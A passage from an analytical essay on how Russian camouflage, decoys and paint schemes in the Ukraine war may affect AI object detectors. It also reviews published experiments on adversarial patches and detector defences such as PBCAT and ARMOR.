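Even without a helicopter on it, a flat painting has obvious faults. It casts no shadow, and a painted shadow matches only one position of the sun. When photographed at an angle, the painting looks shorter and doesn't show the sides and tail that a real aircraft would. Africk therefore thinks the silhouettes may be meant for attack drones with basic cameras, or may make it slightly harder to work out where Russia keeps its aircraft.

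Decoy aircraft should be more convincing in coarse satellite images than in sharp ones. A Su-30 is about 22 m long, which is 73 pixels at 30 cm per pixel but only 7 at 3 m. At 7 pixels, a detector can use little besides a pale or dark shape, and the shadow has lost much of its detail. An analyst with daily images could still notice that the same aircraft never moves.

Some decoys may be meant to fool people rather than software. The War Zone's *Submarine Decoy Appears On Russian Naval Base Pier* quotes the ministry's judgement that vessels painted on quaysides were probably meant to confuse the operators of Ukrainian drones. One submarine silhouette also had a raised fake sail (the tower on top of the hull), which would cast a shadow.

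Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs* adds that Russia had set up dummy aircraft and laid tyres on their wings. Ukrainska Pravda's account of the same update mentions dummies and tyres but does not specify that the tyres were on the dummies. Their placement matters because it bears on whom the dummies were meant to fool. If tyres make software miss aircraft, they would make a dummy less effective as a decoy against software. They would make sense on a dummy meant to fool people, who by then expected to see tyres on Russian bombers.

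The Aviationist also mentions inflatable tanks and wooden rocket launchers, and The War Zone reports that Ukraine has used physical decoys more than Russia has. A three-dimensional dummy casts a shadow and has a plausible shape from every side. A detector that draws a box around a good decoy is working as trained, because the decoy looks like the labelled examples, so the operator needs information from outside the image to recognise it as a decoy.

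In August 2024, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an adversary with advanced algorithms would immediately discount a bare inflatable F-35, so a useful decoy has to imitate a real aircraft's signature and "pattern of life", as quoted by The War Zone. This could include heat, radio signals, and crews and fuel trucks coming and going, which make a good decoy much more expensive than the fabric alone. These additions matter against a defender who combines several sensors over days or weeks. A cheap dummy may be enough to fool a detector that examines one optical image at a time, because it can't observe heat, radio signals or movement over time.

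The British ministry, whose government supports Ukraine, judged that this deception was unlikely to reduce Russian losses of aircraft and ships significantly. That forecast does not measure how many drones or analysts mistook paint for an aircraft.

### Repainted warships

In June 2023 the frigate *Admiral Essen* appeared in satellite images with a dark bow and stern and an ordinary grey middle. Naval News' *Russian Navy Attempts To Disguise Its Most Powerful Warship In Black Sea* interpreted the paint as an attempt to make Ukrainian drone operators misidentify their target. Several more ships soon had similar paint, and the crew of the Black Sea Fleet's flagship, *Admiral Makarov*, also blacked out its helicopter pad.

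Darkening a ship's bow and stern is meant to make them merge with dark water, so the ship looks shorter. If 20 m disappeared at each end of a 130 m frigate, the remaining 90 m would suggest a much smaller class of warship. At 3 m per pixel, the ship's apparent length would drop from 43 pixels to 30. Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* suggests that software may be easier to fool than an experienced analyst, because it may identify ships by their length and shape. That is plausible, but the article describes no test on optical images.

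The article describes a test in which Satim, an image analysis company, ran its ship-recognition software on a radar satellite image of Sevastopol. The software identified the classes of ships that other sources showed to be camouflaged. This is a rare public test of a detector on real wartime camouflage, but it was a company's demonstration, and the article doesn't report how many ships the software missed or misidentified. The quoted accuracy of over 90 per cent is for the system in general.

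The result was also predictable, since ordinary paint hardly changes a radar echo. It is good evidence that a second sensor can defeat painted camouflage, but it provides no evidence about whether the paint works against the first sensor.

Radar deception also went badly for Russia. In 2022 its navy moored barges with radar reflectors near ports and bridges to disrupt radar images, but later gave up. Naval News writes that most observers agree it did not work. Reflectors succeeded in simulation in *SAIPAS*, but the two results don't conflict, because the aim there was to make software confuse one vehicle with another, not to hide a bridge.

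The War Zone had described the black paint on the ships as specially formulated to suppress infrared and so defeat the same missiles the tyres were meant to defeat. On the night of 4 March 2024, Ukrainian sea drones filmed the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov* in infrared as they attacked it, and a nearby merchant ship filmed it with an ordinary camera. Sutton compared the two videos in *Russian Navy's Deceptive Camouflage In Black Sea Not Effective Against Infrared*. The black areas are obvious in the ordinary video but not noticeable in infrared. Ordinary paint should look like this at night, when no sunlight warms black areas more than grey ones. The comparison covers only one ship on one night, but it is more direct than any evidence available for the tyres.

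Sutton had suggested since 2023 that the paint was meant to complicate satellite analysis, especially by software or people in a hurry, and to confuse sea drone pilots. The painters emphasised the sides on some ships and the top on others, which would fit both aims.

In July 2026, two missile corvettes near St Petersburg appeared in a different paint scheme, with white rectangles on black bows and a chequered pattern on one ship's stern. Sutton (2026), in *Russian Navy Reverts To Dazzle Camouflage To Hide From Drones*, thinks this scheme is aimed at human drone pilots. It resembles the dazzle paint of the world wars, which was meant to make a ship's speed and heading hard to judge. Sutton adds that the Russian navy's earlier deceptions generally had poor results.

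### Striped trucks in 2026

The clearest case of camouflage aimed at AI began in late May 2026, when pictures appeared of Russian trucks covered in white stripes. The War Zone identified two patterns, zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls, both painted over the standard dark green and across the wheels. At the time, Ukraine was attacking supply trucks with drones up to 200 km behind the front.

*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reposted by Modern Ghana, reports a pro-Russian blogger's claim that the stripes are meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made drone that uses AI in the last phase of its flight. The bloggers in the article are not the Russian army, but they are closer to it than the Western analysts who had to guess about the tyres. One of the bloggers doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms.

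According to RFE/RL, the Hornet drone's operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, said that a human always authorises the strike. Stripes on a truck could therefore stop the software from flagging it, or make the software lose it after the operator has chosen it. An operator who notices the truck unaided can get round the first problem but not necessarily the second.

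Two academics explained to RFE/RL why stripes might work. Geert De Cubber of the Belgian military academy said that a detector learns to associate colours, textures and patterns with labels, so a pattern missing from its training data should affect its performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas called the painted trucks "out of distribution", meaning unlike anything the model trained on. Neither reported running a detector on the pictures. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory, notes that humans still fly battlefield drones remotely.

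Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its model on thousands of pictures of painted trucks, and Russia could then change the paint. The swirls may already have been such a change, but they appeared within days of the zebra stripes, probably too soon to be a response to retraining.

Retraining can also cause false alarms. De Cubber pointed out that a model trained to find military buses should not also flag school buses. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warned that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. These trucks share roads with civilians, so a false alarm may send a drone towards a delivery van unless the operator catches the mistake.

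The stripes have drawbacks for the Russians, since they make the truck stand out to a person and mark it as military on a shared road. Marijan also noted that they would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on a thermal camera. The pattern is better suited to use against a drone at close range than against a satellite, because stripes much narrower than 30 cm would blend into an even tone in the sharpest commercial satellite images.

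Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in early June that his units would hit the trucks however Russia painted them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. A commander at war would say this whether or not the paint worked. Even if he is right about his pilots, the paint may still work against the software.

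### How these attackers differ from one with a patch

Painting trucks and airfields does not require the copy of the detector, or good substitute, that a patch designer usually needs. Marijan describes the stripes as relatively quick and cheap. Tyres and black paint probably cost little compared with an A-50, which The Moscow Times prices at $350 million, so they are worth trying even if the chance of saving one aircraft is small.

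It is tempting to assume that a pattern chosen by eye must be weaker than an optimised one. In the notation of the training formula for ground patterns, with $p_0$ as the painted pattern, this is true under one condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, A(x,p_0,t), y)\right] \;\le\; \max_{p \in P}\, \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, A(x,p,t), y)\right] \quad \text{if } p_0 \in P$$

A patch study's results apply to a painted pattern only if the pattern belongs to the set $P$ that the optimiser searched. These studies usually search small flat squares on a roof or strips beside a car. That set excludes white stripes painted over a whole truck, and tyres laid on an aircraft's wing, which stand up from the surface and cast shadows. Even if the best roof decal hides only 2 per cent of vehicles from a detector, a coat of paint might hide far more.

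The simulation by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues gives this some support. Even a random pattern covering most of a car sometimes hid it from the detectors, although the detectors were weak.

Silhouettes and dummies also differ from hiding patches in what the detector should report. It should still report a car that has a patch on its roof, but it should report nothing for an aircraft painted on concrete. Lowering the detection threshold helps the detector find the patched car but makes it more likely to mistake the painting for an aircraft. Most research on aerial patches studies hiding, so it leaves out a large part of what Russian forces do at their airfields.

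Adding a human analyst is a good remedy for tyres, stripes or bright printed sheets, because a person can spot them at once and still recognise what lies underneath. It is much less reliable against a ship's dark bow in a blurred image or a well-made dummy, which can mislead the analyst too.

### Why success is hard to see

Ukraine publishes videos of successful drone strikes but has less reason to publish one of a drone hitting a decoy painted on concrete, and Russia has good reason not to reveal deception that works. Public footage can therefore make camouflage and decoys look less effective than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 drones attack plain trucks and destroy 60, while another 100 attack striped trucks and destroy 30. The stripes would have halved the losses, but the public would see 30 videos of burning striped trucks and conclude that the paint was useless.

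Estimating the effect would require counts of successful and failed attacks on each kind of truck, and a record of whether a person or software was in control. Ukraine's drone units may have such records. Brave1 told RFE/RL that it keeps adapting to new Russian camouflage, but declined to discuss specifics. One would expect that response whether or not the stripes were a serious problem.

Outside researchers could study these tactics without those records. The War Zone published a satellite image of Engels that shows Tu-95s painted on the tarmac next to a real one with tyres on top. A researcher could buy this image and similar ones, run several public detectors on them, and compare the scores for bare bombers, covered bombers and paintings in the same light and at the same resolution. The bare aircraft would serve as the control that most field tests lacked. The sample would be small and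 the detectors would not be Ukraine's, but the study would help quantify Moore's remark about tyres and would cost far less than printing a patch and hiring a drone.

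## Training experiments: does robustness to one attack carry over to another?

A defender can retrain a detector on pictures of striped trucks only after the trucks have appeared. Training on computer-generated attacks can start sooner, but the defender has to guess which kind the enemy will use. A wrong guess matters little if robustness to one kind of attack also protects against the others. Experiments on road signs, pedestrians and cars show that it sometimes does, but their results differ considerably, and few of them used overhead images.

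### Eyeglasses and stop signs

In an early comparison, *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained classifiers on norm-bounded changes, then tested them against two attacks that someone could carry out with a printer: patterned eyeglass frames, which fool face recognition, and stickers on stop signs. They simulated both attacks in stored images without requiring the patterns to survive printing or a change of viewpoint, so real versions should be weaker.

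Before any attack, the face recogniser told ten people apart with 98.9 per cent accuracy. The most robust norm-trained version got fewer than 40 per cent of pictures right against strong eyeglass attacks, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped below 70 per cent.

Wu and colleagues then trained on rectangles instead. They slid a grey rectangle across each training picture to find where it did the most harm, left it there, and used projected gradient descent to choose the pixels inside. For the 32×32-pixel road-sign pictures, the rectangle was 7×7 pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column is accuracy under a sticker attack that ran for 1,000 steps. Randomized smoothing, in the third row, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer.

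| Training | All signs, no attack | Stop signs, no attack | Stop signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7 | 100 | 25 |
| Norm-bounded changes | 97.0 | 97.5 | 42.5 |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Rectangles | 92.5 | 100 | 90.5 |

The test had only 40 stop signs, but the gap between 42.5 and 90.5 per cent is too large to be due to chance. Rectangle training also did much better than norm-bounded training against the eyeglass frames, so the robustness carried over to a shape not used in training. Rectangle training lowered accuracy on ordinary road signs by about 6 percentage points. A quicker way of choosing the rectangle's position lowered it by only 3 points, and accuracy under attack was 84 per cent.

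Wu and colleagues checked whether norm-bounded training had failed because the models were poorly trained, by attacking the same models with norm-bounded changes. A road-sign model trained on changes of up to 16/255 kept 86.8 per cent accuracy when the attacker could change each value by 8/255, while the ordinary model fell to 24.7 per cent. The training had worked against norm-bounded changes, so poor training does not explain why it failed against the other attack.

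A third test used universal patches on faces, and norm-bounded training sometimes lowered accuracy. When the patch covered 5 per cent of the picture, the ordinary model was right 80.7 per cent of the time and the norm-trained model 48.3 per cent. With a patch four times as large, the norm-trained model was more accurate, at 23.5 per cent against 9.8 per cent. On road signs, the norm-trained model was more accurate at every patch size.

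Models trained with rectangles covering about 10 per cent of each face picture kept more than 96 per cent accuracy against patches covering up to 15 per cent. When the patch covered 25 per cent, accuracy fell to 24 or 44 per cent, depending on the shape of the training rectangles. Training on small roof patches may therefore not protect against much larger ones.

Later work on detectors supports training on patches, at least as a defence against other patches. *REAP* (2022) tested whether adversarially trained road-sign detectors had only memorised their training patterns. The strongest attack in the comparison, which fitted patches to a single picture, succeeded 3 per cent of the time against one of these detectors. *IPG* (2025) reports that training on generated patches also helped a detector find partly hidden objects. Part of the gain against patches may therefore come from better recognition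 of partly covered objects in general, which would help a defender but has little to do with adversarial patterns.

### Patches and patterned clothing

In tests on person detectors, robustness to one attack can carry over unevenly to others. *PBCAT* compares detectors trained in several ways, testing each against a patch on the body and two patterns, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, that cover most of a person's clothing. The attacker had full knowledge of each trained detector. The table gives average precision out of 100 for Faster R-CNN.

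| Training | Patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Norm-bounded changes | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Norm-bounded changes and square patches | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Norm-bounded changes and broken-up patches | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on norm-bounded changes, which cannot be worn, helped a lot against adversarial clothing that the detector had never seen. Training on square patches did almost nothing against the clothing and did not help against patches either. The failure against patches is better evidence against this version of patch training than against patch training in general, because this version used mild patches, with changes limited to 64 of the 255 colour levels.

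Training on square patches as well as norm-bounded changes raised the score against patches but lowered it against both kinds of clothing. Only the method in the last row improved all three scores. It divides each patch into 64 small squares and keeps the half that the detector's error is most sensitive to. Evidently, two kinds of attack in the same training run can interfere with each other, and whether they do can depend on how the attacks are generated.

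The pattern changed again with other detectors. For FCOS, norm-bounded training raised the two scores against clothing from about zero to 30.1 and 17.7 but cut the score against patches from 53.9 to 29.9. For DN-DETR, the same training raised the score against patches from 2.4 to 23.5 but left the scores against clothing at or near zero.

The network that training starts from may matter as much as the attack used in training. The norm-trained Faster R-CNN in the table started from a network already adversarially trained on a very large collection of everyday photographs. Another norm-bounded method, which didn't start from such a network, scored 1.4 against AdvTexture, compared with 30.5 for the Faster R-CNN. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't clean, but the gap makes it hard to credit the whole gain to the final round of training.

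### Random patches on cars

No published study appears to train an overhead detector on norm-bounded changes and test it on ground patterns, or the reverse. *ARMOR*, which studies a defence of the same name, comes closest. It trains a car detector on random patches and tests it on optimised ones.

The goal was a method for defenders with few labelled pictures. The experiment used 780 pictures of one street for training and 63 for testing. The detector was YOLOv3, already trained to find cars in aerial photographs. The starting idea is that realistic pictures of cars make up a small, structured part of all possible pixel arrangements (the data manifold), and that a robust detector should rely on the features that matter within it. Earlier methods based on this idea need a large generative model and adversarial training, which both take a lot of data.

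ARMOR replaces them with two simple operations that use the boxes already drawn around the cars. One blacks out everything outside the boxes. The other puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car, with new pixels in every round of training. The training has three phases:

1. Ordinary fine-tuning on pictures of the street.
2. Fine-tuning on the pictures with blacked-out backgrounds.
3. Fine-tuning on a mixture of blacked-out and original pictures.

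The last phase is needed because a detector trained only on black backgrounds can learn to treat anything that isn't black as a car. The researchers also made ten copies of each picture and added simulated weather at random.

They tested two kinds of roof patch. For the transfer patch, the attacker knows only the version of the detector from before fine-tuning, while for the defence-aware patch, the attacker has the finished detector and knows how it was trained. The next table shows the detector's average confidence in real cars as the researchers added each part of the method.

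| Training | No patch | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch | Average precision, defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Simulated weather added | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Random patches added | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Black backgrounds added | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mixed phase added (full ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

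The black backgrounds brought the biggest gain against the defence-aware patch, but they also caused so many false detections that average precision on clean pictures fell to 0.64 until the mixed phase restored it. Training with the mixed phase alone gave a confidence of 0.49, so both phases contributed.

The manifold explanation has weaker support than the method itself. The detector's internal features vary in an estimated 1.64 dimensions for ARMOR and 1.74 for the undefended model. The spread around each estimate was more than 0.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

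Other defences scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against the defence-aware patch. Most of them clean up the image before detection, and the researchers attacked these with the patch they had designed for the plain fine-tuned detector. A patch that also accounted for the clean-up step might have lowered the scores further, so ARMOR's lead is unlikely to come from testing the other defences more harshly.

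The confidence figures make ordinary fine-tuning look worse than it was. With simulated weather, the fine-tuned detector gave patched cars a confidence of only 0.14, but its average precision was 0.95, so it still ranked nearly all the cars above everything else in the pictures. A defender could have found most of them by lowering the threshold. The right threshold would be hard to choose in advance, though, and a low one that works on one street might cause many false alarms on another. Still, a large part of ARMOR's benefit here comes from keeping scores above the usual threshold of 0.5, rather than from finding cars that no other training could find.

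An average of 0.62 also leaves some cars undetected. The standard deviation was 0.20, so if the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the patched cars would score below 0.5. The researchers tried five variations of the defence-aware attack. The strongest, which started from a random pattern instead of the transfer patch, lowered the average to 0.48. That is a better estimate of the worst case than 0.62, though a more determined attacker might lower it further.

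Randomized smoothing failed clearly against roof patches. Confidence was 0.91 on clean pictures but fell to 0.46 with an unoptimised random patch and 0.31 with the transfer patch. The method's guarantees cover small changes spread over the image, not patches. Smoothing had been the better of the two conventional methods on stop signs, but its accuracy against eyeglasses was often close to zero. It can also take thousands of runs of the detector for each frame, which would be a serious obstacle for satellite imagery even if the method worked.

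The researchers also tried adversarial training, which they describe as highly unstable and poor in every setting, though they give no figures. A possible reason is that, according to *PBCAT*, adversarial training of a detector has to start from a network that has itself been adversarially trained, and no such network is available for the YOLO family. The researchers used a YOLO detector and 780 pictures, so the attempt had little chance of working and is weak evidence against adversarial training for a defender with a different detector and more data.

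*ARMOR* also includes a small test of the detector, which had been trained with patches on car roofs, against the strips Du and colleagues designed to go around the car. The detector's confidence was 0.78, slightly higher than with the transfer roof patch, while other defences scored between 0.21 and 0.66. This is encouraging, but the strips were designed to beat the undefended detector. The researchers did not make strips designed to beat the defended one, which they say would take over 600 times as much computing as a roof patch.

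ARMOR also outperformed ordinary fine-tuning in a second location and on a second detector. On 541 drone pictures of a crowded car park, confidence against the defence-aware patch was 0.71 with ARMOR and 0.43 with ordinary fine-tuning. On YOLOv11n, a detector small enough to run on a drone, ARMOR scored 0.68 against a patch designed for YOLOv3, compared with 0.55 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Printed patches and moving cars

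ARMOR did just as well against printed patches on cars in the street. Its average confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.01 for the undefended detector.

It is unclear who filmed these cars, because the paper describes printing the patch and sticking it on a roof but does not say whether the team did this itself. The street and the split into 780 and 63 pictures match those in the study by Du and colleagues, who had 4,699 frames of that street with printed patches in place. According to Kegard's *adversarial-yolov3-cowc*, a copy of Du and colleagues' code repository, anyone can download images from that physical test. ARMOR's clean scores in the printed test are identical to those for the 63 stored pictures, so its team probably did not film bare cars for comparison.

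The undefended detector's score of 0.01, however, is far lower than Du and colleagues' footage would suggest. Printed roof patches there left the cars with about 20 to 34 per cent of their original score, which should mean an average of around 0.2 or 0.3. The team may have filmed new cars, used only some of the old frames, or counted every undetected car as zero. Until this is explained, it would be a mistake to count the result as a second, independent demonstration that printed patches work. It is still useful evidence about the defence, because all three detectors were tested on the same frames.

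The team seems to have filmed a test of motion blur, using three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors. With a printed patch, ARMOR scored 0.59, ordinary fine-tuning 0.23 and the undefended detector 0.11. Without a patch, ARMOR scored 0.65, ordinary fine-tuning 0.95 and the undefended detector 0.92. The researchers suspect that blur hurts ARMOR more because it relies so heavily on the car's own appearance, which blur changes.

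For many defenders this would be a bad tradeoff. Under the same bell-curve approximation, a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.27 would put nearly three in ten unpatched moving cars below the threshold. Most cars carry no patch, so a detector like this would miss far more vehicles because of ordinary movement than because of attacks. Training on blurred cars as well might fix the problem, but the paper does not report testing this.

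### How far such gains hold

A defence that does well in its own paper often does worse when others test it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences under the same conditions, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The images show pedestrians at ground level, and most of the defences try to find and remove the patch rather than retrain the detector. The benchmark did not include ARMOR, but it gives some idea of how ARMOR's results might change in a broader test.

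Without a defence, the average precision for people was 30.7. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5, but its worst result was 55.8. Another defence, DIFFender, averaged 56.2, with a worst result of 12.0. ARMOR has been tested against variations of essentially one attack, so it may have a similar weakness that its published averages don't show.

Attackers who knew about the defence did considerably better. Zheng and colleagues found that some defences, such as SAC, were easy to bypass, while others held up fairly well. NAPGuard, which looks for patches with a second detector, averaged 85.8 in the benchmark's standard tests when protecting Faster R-CNN. In *PBCAT*, where the attacker knew about NAPGuard, it scored 47.0 against a patch and 2.2 against AdvTexture clothing. The two studies used different attacks, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

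A good result on pedestrians also doesn't guarantee one on cars seen from above. PAD was among the top three defences in the benchmark and one of the hardest to bypass, but in the ARMOR study its confidence was only 0.48 against the transfer patch. In one example it found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had covered. PAD also takes about 32 seconds to process an image 416 pixels square. At that speed, a satellite scene 10,000 pixels on each side would take more than five hours.

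The benchmark's most hopeful result is that retraining defences on many types of patch also helped against types they had not seen. Zheng and colleagues collected 94 types of patch and retrained three defences on a large part of the collection, which raised average precision by a mean of 15.09 points. Against two types left out of the training data, the mean gain was about 29 points, mainly because the original defences had done so badly. The gains varied between defences. Against one of the unfamiliar types, average precision rose from 4 to 71 with SAC but only from 18 to 22 with another defence, Adyolo.

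*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), however, reports that patch detectors do not easily become robust to new patches through standard changes to the training images or added noise. The two findings are compatible because brightening, rotating or adding noise to the same few patches does not produce the variety that comes from making patches with many different methods.

For the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 types of printed patch with a phone from 3, 6 and 9 m. Defences that had worked against digital patches generally still worked, but PAD dropped behind several others because it often mistook people for patches. The attacks were already weaker at 9 m than at close range, so the test provides little evidence about a camera 60 m up, let alone a satellite.

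### Nets, paint and decoys

None of these experiments tested a detector against a real camouflage net, a repainted vehicle or a dummy aircraft, but some are similar enough to such tests to suggest what would happen.

The patterned clothing in *PBCAT* is the best stand-in for paint because it covers most of the surface. If the results for people carry over to vehicles, training on small patches alone would do little to help a detector recognise a fully painted truck. Adding faint changes across the whole image during training might help. Russia's white stripes are not optimised, though, so they should be easier to resist than clothing patterns optimised with full knowledge of the detector.

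Tyres on a wing are more like the random patches in ARMOR, since both are unoptimised objects that hide part of the target. Ordinary fine-tuning was already good enough against random patches, which in the car park lowered the fine-tuned detector's confidence only from 0.94 to 0.93, and ARMOR's from 0.90 to 0.89. A defender worried mainly about improvised clutter might gain more from labelled images of the site being monitored than from any special defence. However, forty tyres on a bomber may be harder to handle than one square patch on a car.

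A net poses a different problem because it can hide nearly the whole vehicle. In *PBCAT*, doubling the width of the training patches cut the detector's score from 78.3 to 63.4 against patches and from 50.8 to 24.6 against AdvTexture. The researchers guess that large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that larger patches were easier to locate, but the person underneath was harder to recover. It would probably be more useful to teach a detector to report the net itself and let an analyst decide what might be under it.

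Training on patches gives no protection against decoys, because the detector has to reject decoys rather than find them. ARMOR's black backgrounds might even make decoys more convincing, because they teach the detector to ignore the surroundings, where a missing shadow or the absence of fuel trucks could give a decoy away. This is a guess based on the method, and a few dozen satellite images of painted decoy aircraft would be enough to test it.

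### The cost of training against several attacks

A defender who expects several kinds of attack can include them all in one training run. In the notation of the earlier training formula, with a separate set of patterns $P_j$ for each kind of attack, the goal becomes

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_j w_j \max_{p \in P_j} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,t}\left[L(\theta, A_j(x,p,t), y)\right]$$

where $A_j$ places the pattern in the scene and the weight $w_j$ expresses how much the defender cares about attack $j$. An experiment can measure how well the detector resists each attack, but it can't supply the weights. They depend on what the enemy is likely to do and on how much harm each kind of error would cause.

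The computing cost depends heavily on the method. *PBCAT* estimates that applying the rectangle training of Wu and colleagues to a detector would take

$$n(t+k)$$

passes through the network for each training step, where $n$ is the number of objects in the picture, $t$ the number of positions to try and $k$ the number of steps for choosing the pixels. With 30 positions and 50 steps, which are among the settings used on faces, an aerial picture of 100 parked cars would need 8,000 passes. *PBCAT* avoids this by updating the attack and the detector from the same calculation, which takes one pass.

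Training on patches and norm-bounded changes together took longer than training on norm-bounded changes alone. On eight graphics cards, the time rose from 34 to 44 hours for Faster R-CNN, from 26 to 38 for FCOS and from 32 to 48 for DN-DETR. A large organisation could manage these training times, but the data may be harder to find, since the training used 118,287 labelled images, about 150 times as many as ARMOR had.

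The combined training lowered Faster R-CNN's score on clean, ordinary photographs of people only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4. But ARMOR's motion-blur test shows that a small loss on familiar pictures can accompany a large one under other conditions. A defender should therefore measure the loss in accuracy under haze, low sun, unusual viewing angles and movement as well as on a standard test set.

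### What to train against

The case for training on pixel changes is mainly practical, because a computer can make them for any picture without assuming anything about printers, paint or the size of a patch. Du and colleagues consider digital attacks useful mainly as a source of examples for adversarial training. The clothing results support this use, since norm-bounded training gave one detector some resistance to patterns it had never seen. But an attacker on the ground can also make a large change in one place, which small changes across the whole image do not include, and the FCOS detector became much easier to fool with a patch after norm-bounded training. Pixel changes are worth trying as one part of training, provided that someone then tests the detector on the attacks that matter.

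Realistic patches have the advantage of resembling something an enemy could lay on a roof. They produced the clearest gains on stop signs, and the results on road-sign detectors suggest that these gains were not just memorisation. *PBCAT* argues that digital tests of such defences are sufficient because attacks usually become weaker outdoors. They usually do, but Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' cheap car camouflage became more effective in a more realistic renderer. The larger objection is that an enemy may never use an optimised patch. The deception seen in Ukraine consists of tyres, paint and dummies, and a detector could become very good at resisting patches without improving against any of these.

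Another option is to train on as much varied camouflage and as many decoys as possible instead of optimised attacks. This prepares the detector for methods that armies are known to use, and it is the only one of these approaches that can include correctly labelled decoys. ARMOR was never trained on optimised patches but still resisted them better than its rivals, which gives this approach some support. However, random patches alone raised confidence against the defence-aware patch only from 0.14 to 0.25, and most of the remaining gain came from the black backgrounds. An attacker with a copy of the detector can also search for whatever the collection missed, and the collection goes out of date whenever the enemy changes its paint.

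NIST's 2025 classification of attacks covers machine learning in general and does not prescribe a training set for overhead images, so the choice is left to the defender. Schuyler Moore wanted users at US Central Command to be able to retrain models quickly, an approach closest to collecting images of camouflage as it appears.

Research organisations have done more to provide test data for patches. *APRICOT*, from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, contains over 1,000 photographs of printed patches to help researchers develop defences. It is designed for detectors of everyday objects, so the owner of an overhead detector can't use it to choose a training method. A similar public collection of satellite and drone pictures, showing nets, painted vehicles, dummies and printed patches beside plain controls, would let researchers run the missing comparisons between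 attacks.
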